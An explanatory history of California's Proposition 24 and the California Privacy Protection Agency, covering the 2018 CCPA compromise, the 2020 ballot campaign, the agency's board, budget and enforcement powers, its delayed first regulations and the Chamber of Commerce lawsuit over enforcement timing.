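# Californians for Consumer Privacy and the creation of the California Privacy Protection Agency

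## The ballot measure that created a privacy agency

The California Privacy Protection Agency writes and enforces the rules under California's main consumer privacy law. It is the first U.S. state regulator devoted to privacy and has used the public name CalPrivacy since 2025. California voters created it in November 2020 by approving Proposition 24, formally the California Privacy Rights Act of 2020. Alastair Mactaggart, a Bay Area real estate developer who later joined the agency's board, put the measure on the ballot and paid for nearly all of the campaign through his group, Californians for Consumer Privacy.

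The Legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) in June 2018, before the agency existed, and the law took effect in January 2020. It lets Californians find out what personal information a business has collected about them, have the business delete it, and tell the business not to sell it. The CCPA originally covered companies that had more than $25 million in annual revenue, handled the data of at least 50,000 consumers, households or devices a year, or earned at least half of their revenue from selling personal data.

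Only the state Department of Justice, headed by the Attorney General, could seek penalties for breaking these rules, according to the California Secretary of State's 2020 voter guide. Penalties were up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation was intentional. A business paid no penalty if it fixed the problem within 30 days of being told about it (the "cure period"). Individuals could sue on their own (a "private right of action") only over certain data breaches. They could claim $100 to $750 per breach, or their actual losses if greater, but the business first had 30 days to respond. If a company kept selling people's data after they opted out, they could complain to the Attorney General but could not sue under the CCPA.

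### The bargain of 2018

Mactaggart had started with a much harsher proposal. He decided to write a law after a Google engineer at a cocktail party explained to him how the industry tracked people and made money from what it learned, according to the Los Angeles Times article *With Prop. 24, California is trying to rewrite the rules of online privacy*. He worked with Rick Arney, who came from finance, and Mary Stone Ross, a former CIA officer and congressional lawyer who did much of the early drafting.

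The 2018 initiative from Californians for Consumer Privacy would have let people sue for $1,000 per violation, according to a report that summer by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It had no cure period and would also have let district attorneys, county counsel and the attorneys of larger cities bring cases. More than 629,000 voters signed the petition, by the group's count.

Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and other companies backed a committee that raised $2.15 million to fight the initiative. Mactaggart told the IAPP that industry people repeatedly told him they could accept most of the text but "hate your private right of action". Lawmakers then offered to pass a privacy law themselves, sparing him an expensive election, if he withdrew the initiative and left enforcement to the Attorney General.

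In late June, shortly before the withdrawal deadline, the three sponsors decided in a heated phone call to withdraw the measure. Ross wanted to keep it on the ballot but was outvoted two to one, and the group's bylaws required her to sign the withdrawal letter. The sponsors accepted a bill that limited the right to sue to data breaches, on condition that the Attorney General would enforce the rest strictly and have the money to do it. Both houses passed the bill unanimously, and the governor signed it on 28 June 2018.

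Attorney General Xavier Becerra, whose enforcement was supposed to make up for the limits on consumer lawsuits, disliked the bargain almost at once. On 22 August he wrote to the law's legislative sponsors that the private right of action was too narrow and that consumers should be able to seek remedies themselves, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2018). The IAPP's summary of the letter says he also objected to advising businesses and giving them a chance to fix violations before he could act against them, which he thought could create conflicts of interest. Consumer groups repeated his request for a broader right to sue that December, in a letter that the Consumer Federation of America (2018) published. Business lobbyists resisted, and one from the Chamber of Commerce predicted a "class action bonanza", according to the law firm Severson & Werson. The right to sue stayed as it was.

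### Why Mactaggart went back to the ballot

By early 2019 Mactaggart believed the compromise had a fatal flaw. The CCPA did not treat giving data to a "service provider" as a sale, so online advertising companies could operate much as before if each company in the chain signed a contract describing its work as a service. The law was also vague about sharing data without selling it, and companies took advantage of that.

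Ashkan Soltani, a technologist who advised Mactaggart and later became the agency's first director, described the 2019 amendments in The Markup's *Tech on the Ballot* (2020). Insurers and carmakers won exemptions. One very large technology company nearly slipped in a short, reasonable-looking change that would have exempted firms that deal directly with consumers but also collect data through other companies' sites. Soltani said Mactaggart realised that fighting such changes was going to be his life. A voter-approved law could prevent them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *California's Proposition 24* explains that the Legislature could amend the measure only to strengthen privacy.

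Mactaggart also thought the Attorney General's office was too small to police the internet, and its budget figures give that complaint some support. *A Closer Look at the CPRA's Privacy Protection Agency* (Kemp, 2020) reports that the office requested about $4.5 million a year for 23 posts, with two analysts for consumer complaints, and expected to litigate at least three cases a year. Tom Kemp was then a supporter of the measure writing on his own blog, and later became director of the new privacy agency. Becerra had said that he could bring only a handful of cases, according to CBS Sacramento's *Proposition 24, Which Amends Consumer Privacy Laws, Passes* (2020).

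Proposition 24 gave a new agency $10 million a year and the power to investigate companies and fine them without first suing in court. It also ended businesses' automatic right to escape a penalty by fixing a violation within 30 days. The Attorney General kept the power to sue and could tell the agency to halt its work on a case. The findings in *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020*, the text put to voters, call for "an independent watchdog" that would "vigorously enforce the law". Mactaggart did not bring back the general right to sue, but he added one kind of breach to the existing list, the exposure of an email address together with a password or similar information that opens the account.

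### A one-sided campaign

The campaign needed 623,212 valid signatures and submitted 930,983 on 4 May 2020, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 24, Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)*. The measure still almost missed the ballot because the counties' deadline for checking a sample of signatures fell one day after the last date for qualifying. The campaign had to sue to get the check finished in time.

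The Los Angeles Times counted more than $5 million in support of the measure by mid-October and about $20,000 for the main opposition committee. Ballotpedia later listed $6.55 million in support, including $6.50 million from Mactaggart, and $34,440 for two opposition committees. Other counts of the opposition's money run as high as $52,000. Supporters spent about $4.4 million collecting signatures.

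Technology companies had paid to fight the 2018 initiative but spent nothing this time. Their trade group, the Internet Association, testified against the measure at a legislative hearing in the summer but took no formal position once it was on the ballot. Ross, who had hoped for the industry's money, told CalMatters (2020) that the lack of funding was a sign the companies had got what they wanted in private talks with Mactaggart.

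The companies may have stayed silent because they feared an agency less than lawsuits, which would fit what industry people told Mactaggart in 2018 about which part they hated. CalMatters suggested instead that the criticism of Facebook in 2018 had taught companies how bad it looks to campaign against privacy. An advertising lobbyist told the Los Angeles Times that firms were busy surviving the pandemic. The private right of action was the largest enforcement difference between the two initiatives, but too much else had changed in two years for the companies' silence to prove the first explanation.

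### Can an agency stand in for private lawsuits?

The loudest opposition came from Mactaggart's fellow privacy advocates. Jacob Snow, an attorney at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California, told the Los Angeles Times that his group wanted "strong enforceable rights backed up by a private right of action". In a rebuttal printed with the *Argument in Favor of Proposition 24* in the California Secretary of State's official voter guide, the statewide ACLU and two other groups wrote that the measure "restricts Californians from enforcing your own privacy rights in court" and that it asked voters to trust a brand new agency created during a budget crunch.

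The first half of that is misleading, because the restriction dated from 2018 and Proposition 24 loosened it slightly. The worry about budgets was more reasonable, since California had closed a privacy office before. The budget of its Office of Privacy Protection, which helped victims of identity theft and recommended good practice, fell from $1.1 million in 2001 to $500,000 by 2011, and the state closed the office in the 2012 budget cuts. But Kemp used the same history to argue for the measure, because it wrote the agency's $10 million into a law that legislators could not easily undo.

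A larger budget would not resolve the objection raised by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that neither supported nor opposed Proposition 24. EFF argued that no agency, whether new or inside the Attorney General's office, will ever have the resources to pursue every violation, and that businesses may gain too much influence over which cases an agency brings. Private lawsuits avoid both problems because the person whose rights a company has violated decides whether to sue. EFF still considered the end of the cure period a step forward. Its attorney Adam Schwartz conceded that Californians would be better off with an agency than they had been with no privacy law, but he did not think an agency was enough.

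The supporters' own estimate bears out EFF's point about resources. Kemp took the Attorney General's estimate of three litigated cases a year, scaled it up to the agency's budget, and got six to eight cases. That probably underestimates the agency's total work, since it can issue fines without going to court each time. But even several times that number would reach only a small share of the companies the law covers.

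Media Alliance, another opponent, predicted that an agency short of money would go after easy cases and small companies that could not afford good lawyers. Kemp called this speculation. He pointed out that the Attorney General's budget request had assumed complex cases against defendants with large law firms, and he expected the agency to follow the same strategy. Both predictions were speculative, because the board that would choose the cases did not yet exist.

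Ross wanted the state to give Becerra more money to go after technology companies, and suggested that he could share the work with local authorities (Stoller, 2020, *MacTaggart Pushes CCPA Initiative With Former Allies Against Him*). Her alternative involved no new agency and, in its 2020 form, no general right to sue. She had already argued for local enforcement before the CCPA took effect, when she told a forum held by the Attorney General's office that he was not well placed to be the only enforcer of such a broad law. In those remarks, which she published as *Mary Stone Ross: The CCPA needs clarification*, she asked for district attorneys, county counsel and city attorneys to have the power to enforce the law, as in the original initiative.

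Ross's plan had practical advantages. The Attorney General already had staff and had just finished a set of regulations, while a new regulator would have to hire people and write many new rules. But only the Legislature could provide more money and give local prosecutors new powers, and Ross had explained in 2018 why legislators were unlikely to act: "we had the hammer of the initiative", she told the IAPP, and now it was gone.

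Mactaggart claimed that Proposition 24 already met part of her demand because district and city attorneys could bring cases under it. EPIC said the same, reasoning that the measure removed the Attorney General's exclusive authority, and counted 58 district attorneys and four city attorneys who could act. If they were right, the measure restored one of the enforcers that the 2018 bargain had removed. But the official analysis in the voter guide mentions only the Department of Justice and the new agency, so voters had reason to be unsure whether local prosecutors could enforce the law.

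His answer on private lawsuits was more personal. "Whether I'm misguided or naive or whatever, I figure we had a deal," he told the Los Angeles Times. His first draft had included the right to sue, but he gave it up in return for the 2018 law, and he felt bound by that deal even though this was a new initiative.

Others who remembered the deal thought Mactaggart had already broken it. The California Chamber of Commerce says on its CalChamber site that the 2018 agreement made the Attorney General the only enforcer, a term that Proposition 24 undid. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argued in *Californians: Vote No on Prop. 24* that the deal was meant to make the CCPA ordinary legislation, and that Mactaggart was now putting it beyond the Legislature's control. On either account, Mactaggart kept the term that businesses cared about most and dropped others. Soltani's explanation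 in The Markup is blunter and perhaps more convincing. He called a private right of action "essentially nuclear for the companies" and doubted that any state or federal law would ever include one. That is a judgment about what could pass, so it doesn't answer EFF's objection.

Voters approved Proposition 24 on 3 November 2020 by 9,384,625 votes to 7,305,431, or 56.23%. Mactaggart's group had advertised 88% support in a June poll, and in KQED's *Californians Say Yes to Expanding Nation's Toughest Data Privacy Law*, Ross called the result "unexpectedly close". A no vote would have left the Department of Justice to enforce the law, as the California Secretary of State's guide explained, and would not have extended the right to sue beyond data breaches.

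The measure left legislators free to widen that right later, as its supporters had said in their ballot argument. The ACLU of Northern California, which had opposed the measure, soon called on the Legislature to build on Proposition 24 and "impose substantial consequences on companies that break the law". Most of the measure would not take effect until January 2023, but the part that created the agency applied immediately.

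## The agency's board, money and powers

The sections of Proposition 24 that created the agency took effect on 16 December 2020, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.199.10* (2026), a copy of the current statute. They put a five-member board in charge and guaranteed the agency an income. Mactaggart, who wrote the measure, protected that income much more strongly than he protected the board members, whom state politicians can dismiss at any time.

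### Five seats and four appointing authorities

The Governor appoints the chair and one other member. The Attorney General, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint one member each. Under the measure, whose text appears in Greenberg Traurig's *Establishment of California Privacy Protection Agency*, they should choose Californians with expertise in privacy, technology and consumer rights.

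Members may serve for up to eight years in a row. They must stay free of outside influence and may not take instructions from anyone, but they serve "at the pleasure of their appointing authority", which can remove them without giving a reason. A governor who may not tell the chair how to vote on a fine could therefore still replace the chair after the vote. This risk is limited because no official appoints more than two of the five members.

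Board members work part-time and receive $100 for each day of work, adjusted for the cost of living. For a year after leaving, a member may not work for a business that faced an enforcement case under the CCPA during the member's time on the board or in the five years before it. For two years after leaving, a member may not accept payment to represent anyone before the agency in order to influence it. Neither rule stops a member from immediately joining a technology company that faced no such case in that period.

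The measure allowed 90 days for the first appointments, and state officials announced them on 17 March 2021, a day after that period ended. Governor Gavin Newsom chose Jennifer Urban, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, as chair, and John Christopher Thompson, who handled government relations for the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics, as a member. Attorney General Becerra chose Angela Sierra, who had overseen his department's privacy unit. The Senate nominated Lydia de la Torre, who taught privacy law at Santa Clara University, and Speaker Anthony Rendon chose Vinhcent Le, an attorney who worked on consumer privacy and algorithmic bias at the Greenlining Institute.

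The biographies in the California Attorney General's *California Officials Announce California Privacy Protection Agency Board Appointments* (2021) show obvious expertise for four of the five appointees. Thompson's covers Congress, an electric utility and the Olympics but does not mention privacy or technology, so the expertise requirement seems to give the appointing officials wide discretion.

Urban is the only original member still on the board, according to the member list in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) for November.

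| Appointing authority | First member, March 2021 | Member in between | Member in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor (chair) | Jennifer Urban | None | Jennifer Urban |
| Governor | John Christopher Thompson | Jeffrey Worthe | Jill Hamer, since August 2025 |
| Attorney General | Angela Sierra | None | Alastair Mactaggart, since October 2022 |
| Senate Rules Committee | Lydia de la Torre | None | Drew Liebert, since April 2024 |
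| Speaker of the Assembly | Vinhcent Le | Brandie Nonnecke | Nicole Ozer, since December 2025 |

IAPP's *New member of the CPPA Board appointed* describes de la Torre as having finished a three-year term. The statute sets no term other than the eight-year limit, so the Senate may have treated its seat as a shorter appointment than the law allows.

Rob Bonta, Becerra's successor as Attorney General, appointed Mactaggart to replace Sierra, and Mactaggart started immediately, according to IAPP's *Mactaggart appointed to CPPA Board* (2022). Mactaggart's measure had ended the Attorney General's sole control of enforcement, and he now holds the board seat that the Attorney General fills. He helps write the detailed rules under a law he drafted and judge companies accused of breaking it.

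Ozer founded the technology and civil liberties program at the ACLU of Northern California and spent more than 20 years at the organisation, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *About CalPrivacy*. The ACLU of Northern California opposed Proposition 24 in 2020. The Record's *California privacy agency appoints surveillance expert to board* suggested that adding a strong supporter of civil liberties to such a small board could significantly affect the agency's work.

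The board must adopt regulations and decide enforcement cases itself, but it may let the chair or the executive director handle other business between meetings. It does most of this work in public. State law requires ten days' notice of a regular meeting and forbids a majority of members, meaning three or more, from discussing board business privately, including by phone, according to the agency's handbook for board members (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2024). Two members can still meet privately as an advisory subcommittee.

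Becerra won the November 2026 election for governor (Kuang, 2026, *It's official*) and takes office in January 2027. He could replace both Urban and Hamer at once, or keep them. Even if he keeps Urban, the eight-year limit will require him to find a new chair by March 2029.

Becerra gains no control over the other three seats. Attorney General Rob Bonta won re-election, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Rob Bonta Wins 2nd Term Over Michael Gates*, and so keeps control of Mactaggart's seat. The board, not the governor, will also choose the successor to Tom Kemp, the executive director, who announced in November that he was leaving. Becerra's complaints about the CCPA in 2018 give some reason to expect him to favour enforcement, but two votes would not be enough to impose his view.

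### A guaranteed budget and two growing extras

Proposition 24 set aside $5 million for the agency in the 2020–21 fiscal year and $10 million in every year after that, adjusted for the cost of living. Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.199.95* shows that the guarantee is still in the law. The Legislature can add to this amount but cannot easily reduce it.

The agency had funding before it had staff. It hired its first employee in October 2021, after the first fiscal year had ended, and the statute required the Attorney General to lend it staff in the meantime, at the agency's expense. By the end of 2024 it had just over 40 employees and a 2024–25 budget of $12.8 million, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists 54 positions and a budget of about $15.8 million. The two staff figures are not quite comparable, because positions are posts that the state has authorised,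 some of which may be empty.

*Administrative & Budget Update*, which deputy director of administration Von Chitambira (2026) presented to the board in August, shows a 2026–27 budget of $19.7 million and nine more positions, which would bring the total to a little over 60. The Attorney General's office had requested far fewer positions, 23, to enforce the original CCPA, but the agency's staff also write regulations, run the data broker registry and teach the public about privacy.

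The agency's 2026–27 budget is $3.1 million larger than the previous year's revised $16.6 million, but only $204,000 of the increase comes from the state's General Fund, which pays the amount voters guaranteed. The General Fund provides $12.6 million of the 2026–27 budget. Another $5.7 million comes from the Data Brokers' Registry Fund, which holds brokers' registration fees, and $1.3 million comes from the Consumer Privacy Fund, which holds fines.

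The agency planned to spend $2.3 million of the registry money in 2025–26 on contracts for the deletion tool that the Delete Act requires, according to Chitambira's February *Administrative & Budget Update* (2026). Newsom's budget proposal for 2026–27 would also fund six enforcement posts, at a cost of $1.6 million, entirely from registry fees and fines.

The Legislature changed the rules for the Consumer Privacy Fund in June 2025. Under the old rules, which Prighter's *Consumer Privacy Fund* reproduces, fines first covered the costs of the courts, the agency and the Attorney General. The state then had to invest 91% of the remainder and offer 9% as grants. Under the new law, which Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.160* sets out, the agency gets 95% of the fines from its own cases and the Attorney General gets 95% of the penalties from his. The remaining 5% goes to grants for privacy groups,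 children's education about online privacy, and international police cooperation on data breaches. According to an analysis from the Legislature, the change resolved questions about how the two enforcers would share the fund.

Allowing a regulator to keep most of its fines could tempt it to seek large ones. The temptation is limited for now, because the Legislature must still approve the spending and the Consumer Privacy Fund supplies only 7% of the agency's 2026–27 budget. The temptation would grow if the agency depended on fines to pay its investigators.

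### How a case moves from complaint to fine

Anyone can start a case by sending the agency a sworn complaint, and the agency can also start one itself. It may decide not to investigate, or may give the business time to fix the problem. In deciding, the agency can consider whether the business meant to break the law and whether it tried to fix the problem before learning of the complaint. Businesses no longer have a right to time to fix a problem, though they can ask for it. The agency must explain its decision in writing to the person who complained.

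Investigators can demand documents and require witnesses to testify under oath. The agency can also audit businesses, and the law requires it to appoint a Chief Privacy Auditor. Sabrina Boyson Ross, a former public policy director at Meta, holds that post. In August 2026, Chitambira still listed developing an audit team among the agency's future budget needs.

The agency then decides whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the business broke the law. It must notify the business at least 30 days beforehand, summarise the evidence and explain that the business may attend with a lawyer. The proceeding is private unless the business asks to open it to the public. Unlike under the old cure period, a business that fixes its violation during these 30 days can still be fined. The agency must deliver the notice within five years of the violation, with extra time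 if the business fraudulently hid it.

If the agency finds probable cause, it holds a formal hearing under the state's Administrative Procedure Act. The Enforcement Division investigates and presents cases, and the board decides them, according to the agency's *Board decisions* page. The board may reject an administrative law judge's decision but must give its reasons in writing.

The board can order a business to stop the violation, pay a fine, or both. If it finds no violation, it must publish a declaration clearing the business. The maximum fines match the original CCPA penalties of $2,500 and $7,500 per violation, but the higher figure now also applies if the business knew the people involved were under 16, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.155* (2026). The agency adjusts these limits for inflation every two years. Orrick (2024) reported that they would rise to $2,663 and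 $7,988 on 1 January 2025. The next adjustment is due on 1 January 2027.

Those amounts are small for a large company, but they apply to each violation, so the total depends on how the agency counts violations. If it counted a failure that affected 1,000 people as 1,000 violations, the maximum at the lower rate would be about $2.7 million. The sections on the agency's powers do not specify how to count violations. They require the board to consider whether the business cooperated in good faith, which gives companies a reason to settle early.

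A business can challenge the agency's decision in court, but the judge reviews it only for "abuse of discretion", which generally means checking whether the agency followed the law and had evidence for its findings. A company might reasonably want a closer review, since the same agency writes the rules, brings the cases and decides them. But many regulators combine these jobs, and a full retrial of every fine would remove much of the advantage of letting the agency impose fines without suing first. Once the appeals are over, the agency can ask a court clerk to enter a judgment for any unpaid fine.

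Court review might also help consumers. The statute allows "an interested party to the complaint" to challenge the agency's decision, and that could include someone whose complaint the agency refused to investigate. This would be a weak substitute for the private right of action that EFF and the ACLU wanted, because the consumer would be suing the agency, under a test that favours it, and would win no damages from the company.

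### Sharing enforcement with the Attorney General

The Attorney General can still sue companies under the CCPA. He can seek civil penalties up to the same amounts per violation and an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct. *Second California privacy law sets up dual enforcement entities* (McCarty, 2021) reports that by March 2021 Eric Goldman, the law professor who had urged a no vote, was pointing out that the two enforcers had overlapping jurisdiction.

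Where the agency's enforcement powers overlap with the Attorney General's, the statute mostly favours the Attorney General. If he asks the agency to halt an investigation or a case, it must stop, and it can resume only if he decides not to pursue the matter himself. The agency has no matching power over him. But once it has issued an order against a business, he can no longer sue that business for the same violation, as Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.199.90* shows. No business has to pay both a fine and a civil penalty for the same violation.

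This arrangement protects companies from double punishment and lets the Attorney General take over important cases. It also means that an elected official, who appoints one of the agency's board members, can stop the "independent watchdog" that voters were promised, at least while he pursues the case himself. The risk seems modest as long as the two offices cooperate. The 2025 changes to the Consumer Privacy Fund encourage this by letting the Attorney General use penalties from a joint investigation to repay the agency's costs.

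The section on civil penalties does not mention local prosecutors, so the power that Mactaggart and EPIC thought the law gave district attorneys would have to come from another section.

### What kind of first

The agency's 2025 report calls the agency "the first U.S. agency dedicated solely to consumer privacy", which seems to conflict with the history of California's earlier Office of Privacy Protection. A law passed in 2000 created that office within the state's Department of Consumer Affairs, according to the California Attorney General's *Privacy Legislation Enacted in 2000*. IAPP's *The California Office of Privacy Protection* (2011) described it as the first state agency in the country set up explicitly to protect consumer privacy.

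Elsewhere, the same report better describes the agency as "the first dedicated privacy enforcement agency in the country". The old office mainly informed and trained people, and it had to refer complaints to other agencies that could help, according to Public.Law's *CA Gov't Code Section 11549.5*. The office could adopt only a narrow set of regulations, whereas the new agency can write rules for most of the CCPA and fine companies that break them.

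The 2025 report also describes the agency as the nation's only independent privacy agency. The agency's own board and guaranteed income support that description, but until July 2026 the state grouped it under the Business, Consumer Services and Housing Agency, a larger body that oversaw many departments. The state separated the two when it reorganised the larger body, more than five years after voters approved an independent regulator.

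## The first director, the first rules and the lawsuit over enforcement

The agency had a board from March 2021 but no employees until October. The law gave it until 1 July 2022 to finish its first regulations, and it missed that deadline by nearly nine months. The California Chamber of Commerce then sued to delay enforcement of the late rules, and a judge's order gave businesses about seven more months.

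### A board without staff

The five board members first met on 14 June 2021. Officials on loan from other parts of state government helped run it, according to the agency's minutes, *California Privacy Protection Agency Board Meeting* (2021). They included Philip Laird, a lawyer, and Tiffany Garcia, a budget and administration official, both from the Business, Consumer Services and Housing Agency. The chief counsel of the state's Cannabis Control Appeals Panel also attended, and an analyst from a state council on homelessness called the roll.

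The board let its chair, Jennifer Urban, handle daily business such as signing contracts, but only until the next meeting. Members wanted a director quickly, and Garcia expected the search to take three or four months. They agreed to meet every month, but did not meet again until 7 September.

At that September meeting, Urban compared the work to jumping off a cliff and "building the plane on the way down", according to the agency's *Transcription of Recorded Board Meeting* (2021). The members had to create an organisation and write regulations at the same time, and most of their decisions needed cooperation from other state offices. Two-member subcommittees did much of the preparation.

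Applications for director closed on 29 August, as Bloomberg Law reported in *California Privacy Agency Director Applications Under Review* (2021). On 24 September the board met privately for nearly five hours, according to that day's minutes, and chose Ashkan Soltani by three votes to two. Urban, Angela Sierra and Vinhcent Le voted for him, while Lydia de la Torre and John Christopher Thompson voted against. The October minutes record the vote but give no reasons for the split. Both dissenters welcomed Soltani and said the board had also had other very talented candidates.

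Soltani started on 4 October 2021. The board chose him in private, so the best evidence of its reasons is Urban's public introduction two weeks after he started. She stressed that he had helped design both the CCPA and Proposition 24 and had served as a White House adviser. He had also been chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection regulator. His knowledge of the law was obviously useful to the agency, which had less than nine months left to write the rules.

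Soltani had also helped develop Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that signals every website not to sell or share the user's personal information, according to the law firm Hunton. Some law firms were arguing that Proposition 24 would let companies ignore the setting. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, who had worked on the setting with Soltani, told IAPP that this was a bad-faith reading and that he expected the new director to take an "aggressive stance". Eric Goldman, the law professor who had opposed Proposition 24, thought Soltani's background would help him start quickly, but warned that "always prioritizing pro-privacy outcomes" over other interests would serve California badly.

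The board split three to two again on 18 October, this time over how much freedom to give the new director. Thompson and de la Torre wanted the board to approve the director's choice of general counsel and perhaps other senior staff. The majority worried that this would slow hiring. Thompson said his concern was how the board should govern the agency, not Soltani personally.

Soltani left in January 2025, after just over three years. In its statement on his departure, the agency credited him with finishing its first set of privacy regulations and building its enforcement division. Garcia, who had helped the board at its first meeting, became interim director. Tom Kemp, who had argued for Proposition 24 on his blog in 2020, took over that April.

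### How rulemaking passed from the Attorney General

The Attorney General wrote the first CCPA regulations, which took effect in August 2020, and amended them in March 2021. Proposition 24 moved this power to the agency but gave conflicting dates for the transfer. One section set it for the earlier of 1 July 2021 and six months after the agency told the Attorney General it was ready. Another set it for the later of the two, as National Law Review's *California Bill Clarifies Timing for CPRA Rulemaking Authority* (2021) explained. Under the first version, the power would have passed to the agency in July 2021, when it had nobody to write regulations.

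On 5 October 2021, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 694, which settled the conflict, according to Orrick's *California clarifies CPRA rulemaking authority timing* (2021). The transfer would happen on "the later of July 1, 2021, or six months after the agency provides notice", according to the statute as quoted in Sacramento Superior Court's *[Proposed] Order and Judgment* (2023). Since 1 July had already passed, the date depended on when the agency sent its notice.

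Laird had advised the board in June to send the notice immediately and saw no disadvantage. De la Torre replied that an agency without a director was not ready to write rules, and Urban put off the decision. The board voted 5–0 in October to send the notice. The agency's letter, *Notice from the California Privacy Protection Agency Regarding Rulemaking Authority* (2021), is dated 21 October, so rulemaking power passed to the agency on 21 April 2022, about ten weeks before the final rules were due. If the board had followed Laird's advice, it would have had that power by mid-December 2021.

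The late transfer probably did not cause the missed deadline. Laird had told the board that it could begin rulemaking without the formal power, which it needed only when it submitted finished rules to the Office of Administrative Law, the state office that must approve them. He estimated that the rules had to reach that office by mid-May 2022. The agency had the power by then but had not yet published a proposal.

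In September 2021 the board expected to publish a proposal that winter, according to Alston & Bird's *California Privacy Protection Agency Board Meets to Review the CPRA Rulemaking Process*. By October it saw several obstacles. State law requires an economic assessment of any regulations with an expected impact of more than $50 million. The agency would have to find a contractor for the assessment through open bidding, and the Department of Finance could then take up to 60 days to review it. Members also wanted to hear from experts before drafting rules on unfamiliar subjects, but Soltani did not expect to have the staff to organise hearings until December or January.

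Members discussed emergency rules and a request to the Legislature for more time. Le suggested finding "a legislative champion to push back this deadline", according to a transcript quoted in CalChamber's *Petition for Review* (2024). The agency never got an extension. In February 2022 Soltani told the board that its schedule would run "somewhat past" the July deadline.

### Rules on 12 of 15 subjects

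The agency published its proposal on 8 July 2022, a week after the final version was due. It revised the text in November and submitted it in February 2023 to the Office of Administrative Law, which approved the regulations on 29 March. They covered 12 of the 15 new subjects on which Proposition 24 required rules.

The regulations fill in details missing from the statute, including how businesses must handle two rights that Proposition 24 created: to correct inaccurate information and to limit the use of sensitive information, such as precise location. They set standards for avoiding "dark patterns", designs that steer people away from the choice they want. They also specify what a business must put in its contracts with companies that receive its customers' data. Mactaggart had complained in 2019 that online advertisers were using such contracts to avoid the original CCPA.

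The regulations also require businesses that sell or share personal information to obey opt-out preference signals such as Global Privacy Control, as Brookman had predicted.

CalChamber cited estimates that all this would take each business 300 to 1,000 hours or more, and that most businesses would need to hire between one and five people. These figures came from a campaign for more time, so they may be high. But a company with many suppliers could reasonably need more than three months to renegotiate its contracts.

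The agency still had to write rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decision-making technology (ADMT). It invited early comments in February 2023 and released drafts that December, but did not begin the formal process until November 2024. The Office of Administrative Law approved these rules in September 2025, more than three years after they were due.

The main dispute was over how much the rules should cover. Mactaggart, by then a board member, cast the only vote in November 2024 against starting the formal process. He argued that the drafts went well beyond privacy and would burden almost any business that used ordinary software. Defenders of the rules, including labour and consumer groups, replied that software was helping to decide who got a job, a loan or a home, and that people needed to know about such decisions and be able to refuse them. Proposition 24 gave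 them some support, since it told the agency to give people information about automated decisions and a right to opt out. But the measure never defined the technology, so Mactaggart had left the agency to decide what counted. The earlier draft covered some tools that people used to help them decide. The final version moved towards his position by covering only technology that replaces, or largely replaces, human decision-making. The whole board voted for it in July 2025.

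### The Chamber's case for a year's grace

The California Chamber of Commerce sued on 30 March 2023, the day after the first regulations were approved. The defendants included the agency's board members, among them Mactaggart, who had written the measure whose meaning was in dispute. California courts ask what the voters intended, so his own intentions did not decide the case.

The Chamber relied on two dates in the same part of the law. The agency had to adopt final rules by 1 July 2022, and enforcement of Proposition 24's changes "shall not commence until July 1, 2023". The Chamber argued that voters had set the dates a year apart to give businesses time to study the final rules and adapt to them. It also cited the measure's statement of purpose, which promised businesses "clear guidance about their responsibilities". Because the agency finished the rules in March 2023, enforcing them from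 July would give businesses three months instead of a year.

The Chamber asked the court to order the agency to finish the remaining rules promptly. It also asked the court to block enforcement of Proposition 24's changes until a year after the agency had completed rules on all 15 subjects.

The agency answered that nothing in the law required a year between finishing a rule and enforcing it. It also argued that July 2022 might not have been a firm deadline for final rules, although its own rulemaking documents had described it as one. It promised not to enforce the law on the three missing subjects until it had rules for them. On the other 12 subjects, it said it would consider its own delay when deciding whether to pursue a company. The Chamber called this "cold comfort", since businesses would have to rely on the agency's goodwill.

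Judge James Arguelles ruled on 30 June 2023, the day before enforcement was due to begin. He agreed with the Chamber that the July 2022 deadline for the rules was mandatory, and that the two dates showed that voters wanted a gap between the rules and their enforcement. He ruled that the agency could not ignore one date while enforcing the other. But he thought that delaying all enforcement until a year after the last rule would defeat the voters' aim of protecting privacy.

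As a compromise, he made each rule enforceable 12 months after it became final, which meant 29 March 2024 for the first set. He relied on a 2020 decision in which the California Supreme Court adjusted deadlines for redrawing electoral districts because the census was late. He declined to set a date for the remaining rules.

The delay was narrower than the one the Chamber had requested. It applied only to the agency's new regulations. The CCPA, the rights that Proposition 24 had added to it and the Attorney General's older regulations all stayed in force. The agency began its first review of companies' compliance that July, but it could not penalise a company for breaking a requirement that appeared only in the new regulations, such as a detailed standard for website design or contracts. This probably made the new rights harder to enforce where the statute itself was brief.

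### Why the Court of Appeal ended the delay

In August 2023, the agency asked the Court of Appeal to overturn the order, but did not ask it to suspend the order in the meantime. Three judges unanimously ruled for the agency on 9 February 2024 in *California Privacy Protection Agency v. Superior Court of Sacramento County* (2024).

They agreed that the agency had missed a mandatory deadline but rejected the remedy. The Chamber had sought a writ of mandate, a court order that makes a public body carry out a clear legal duty. The agency had a clear duty to finish its rules by July 2022, but the law did not require it to wait a year after finishing them before enforcing them. Arguelles had therefore replaced the measure's enforcement date, 1 July 2023, with a schedule the measure did not contain.

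The judges did not think the two dates were enough to prove the Chamber's theory. The year between them might have been meant for businesses, but it might also have been meant to give the new agency time to hire staff and set up investigation procedures. The official voter guide did not explain the gap.

They added that businesses had other protection, since one of the agency's regulations allows it to consider how long a requirement has been in effect and whether a company has tried in good faith to comply. The rest of the reasoning does not depend on this point, which is the weakest part of the decision because a regulator's option to be lenient is a poor substitute for a right to more time.

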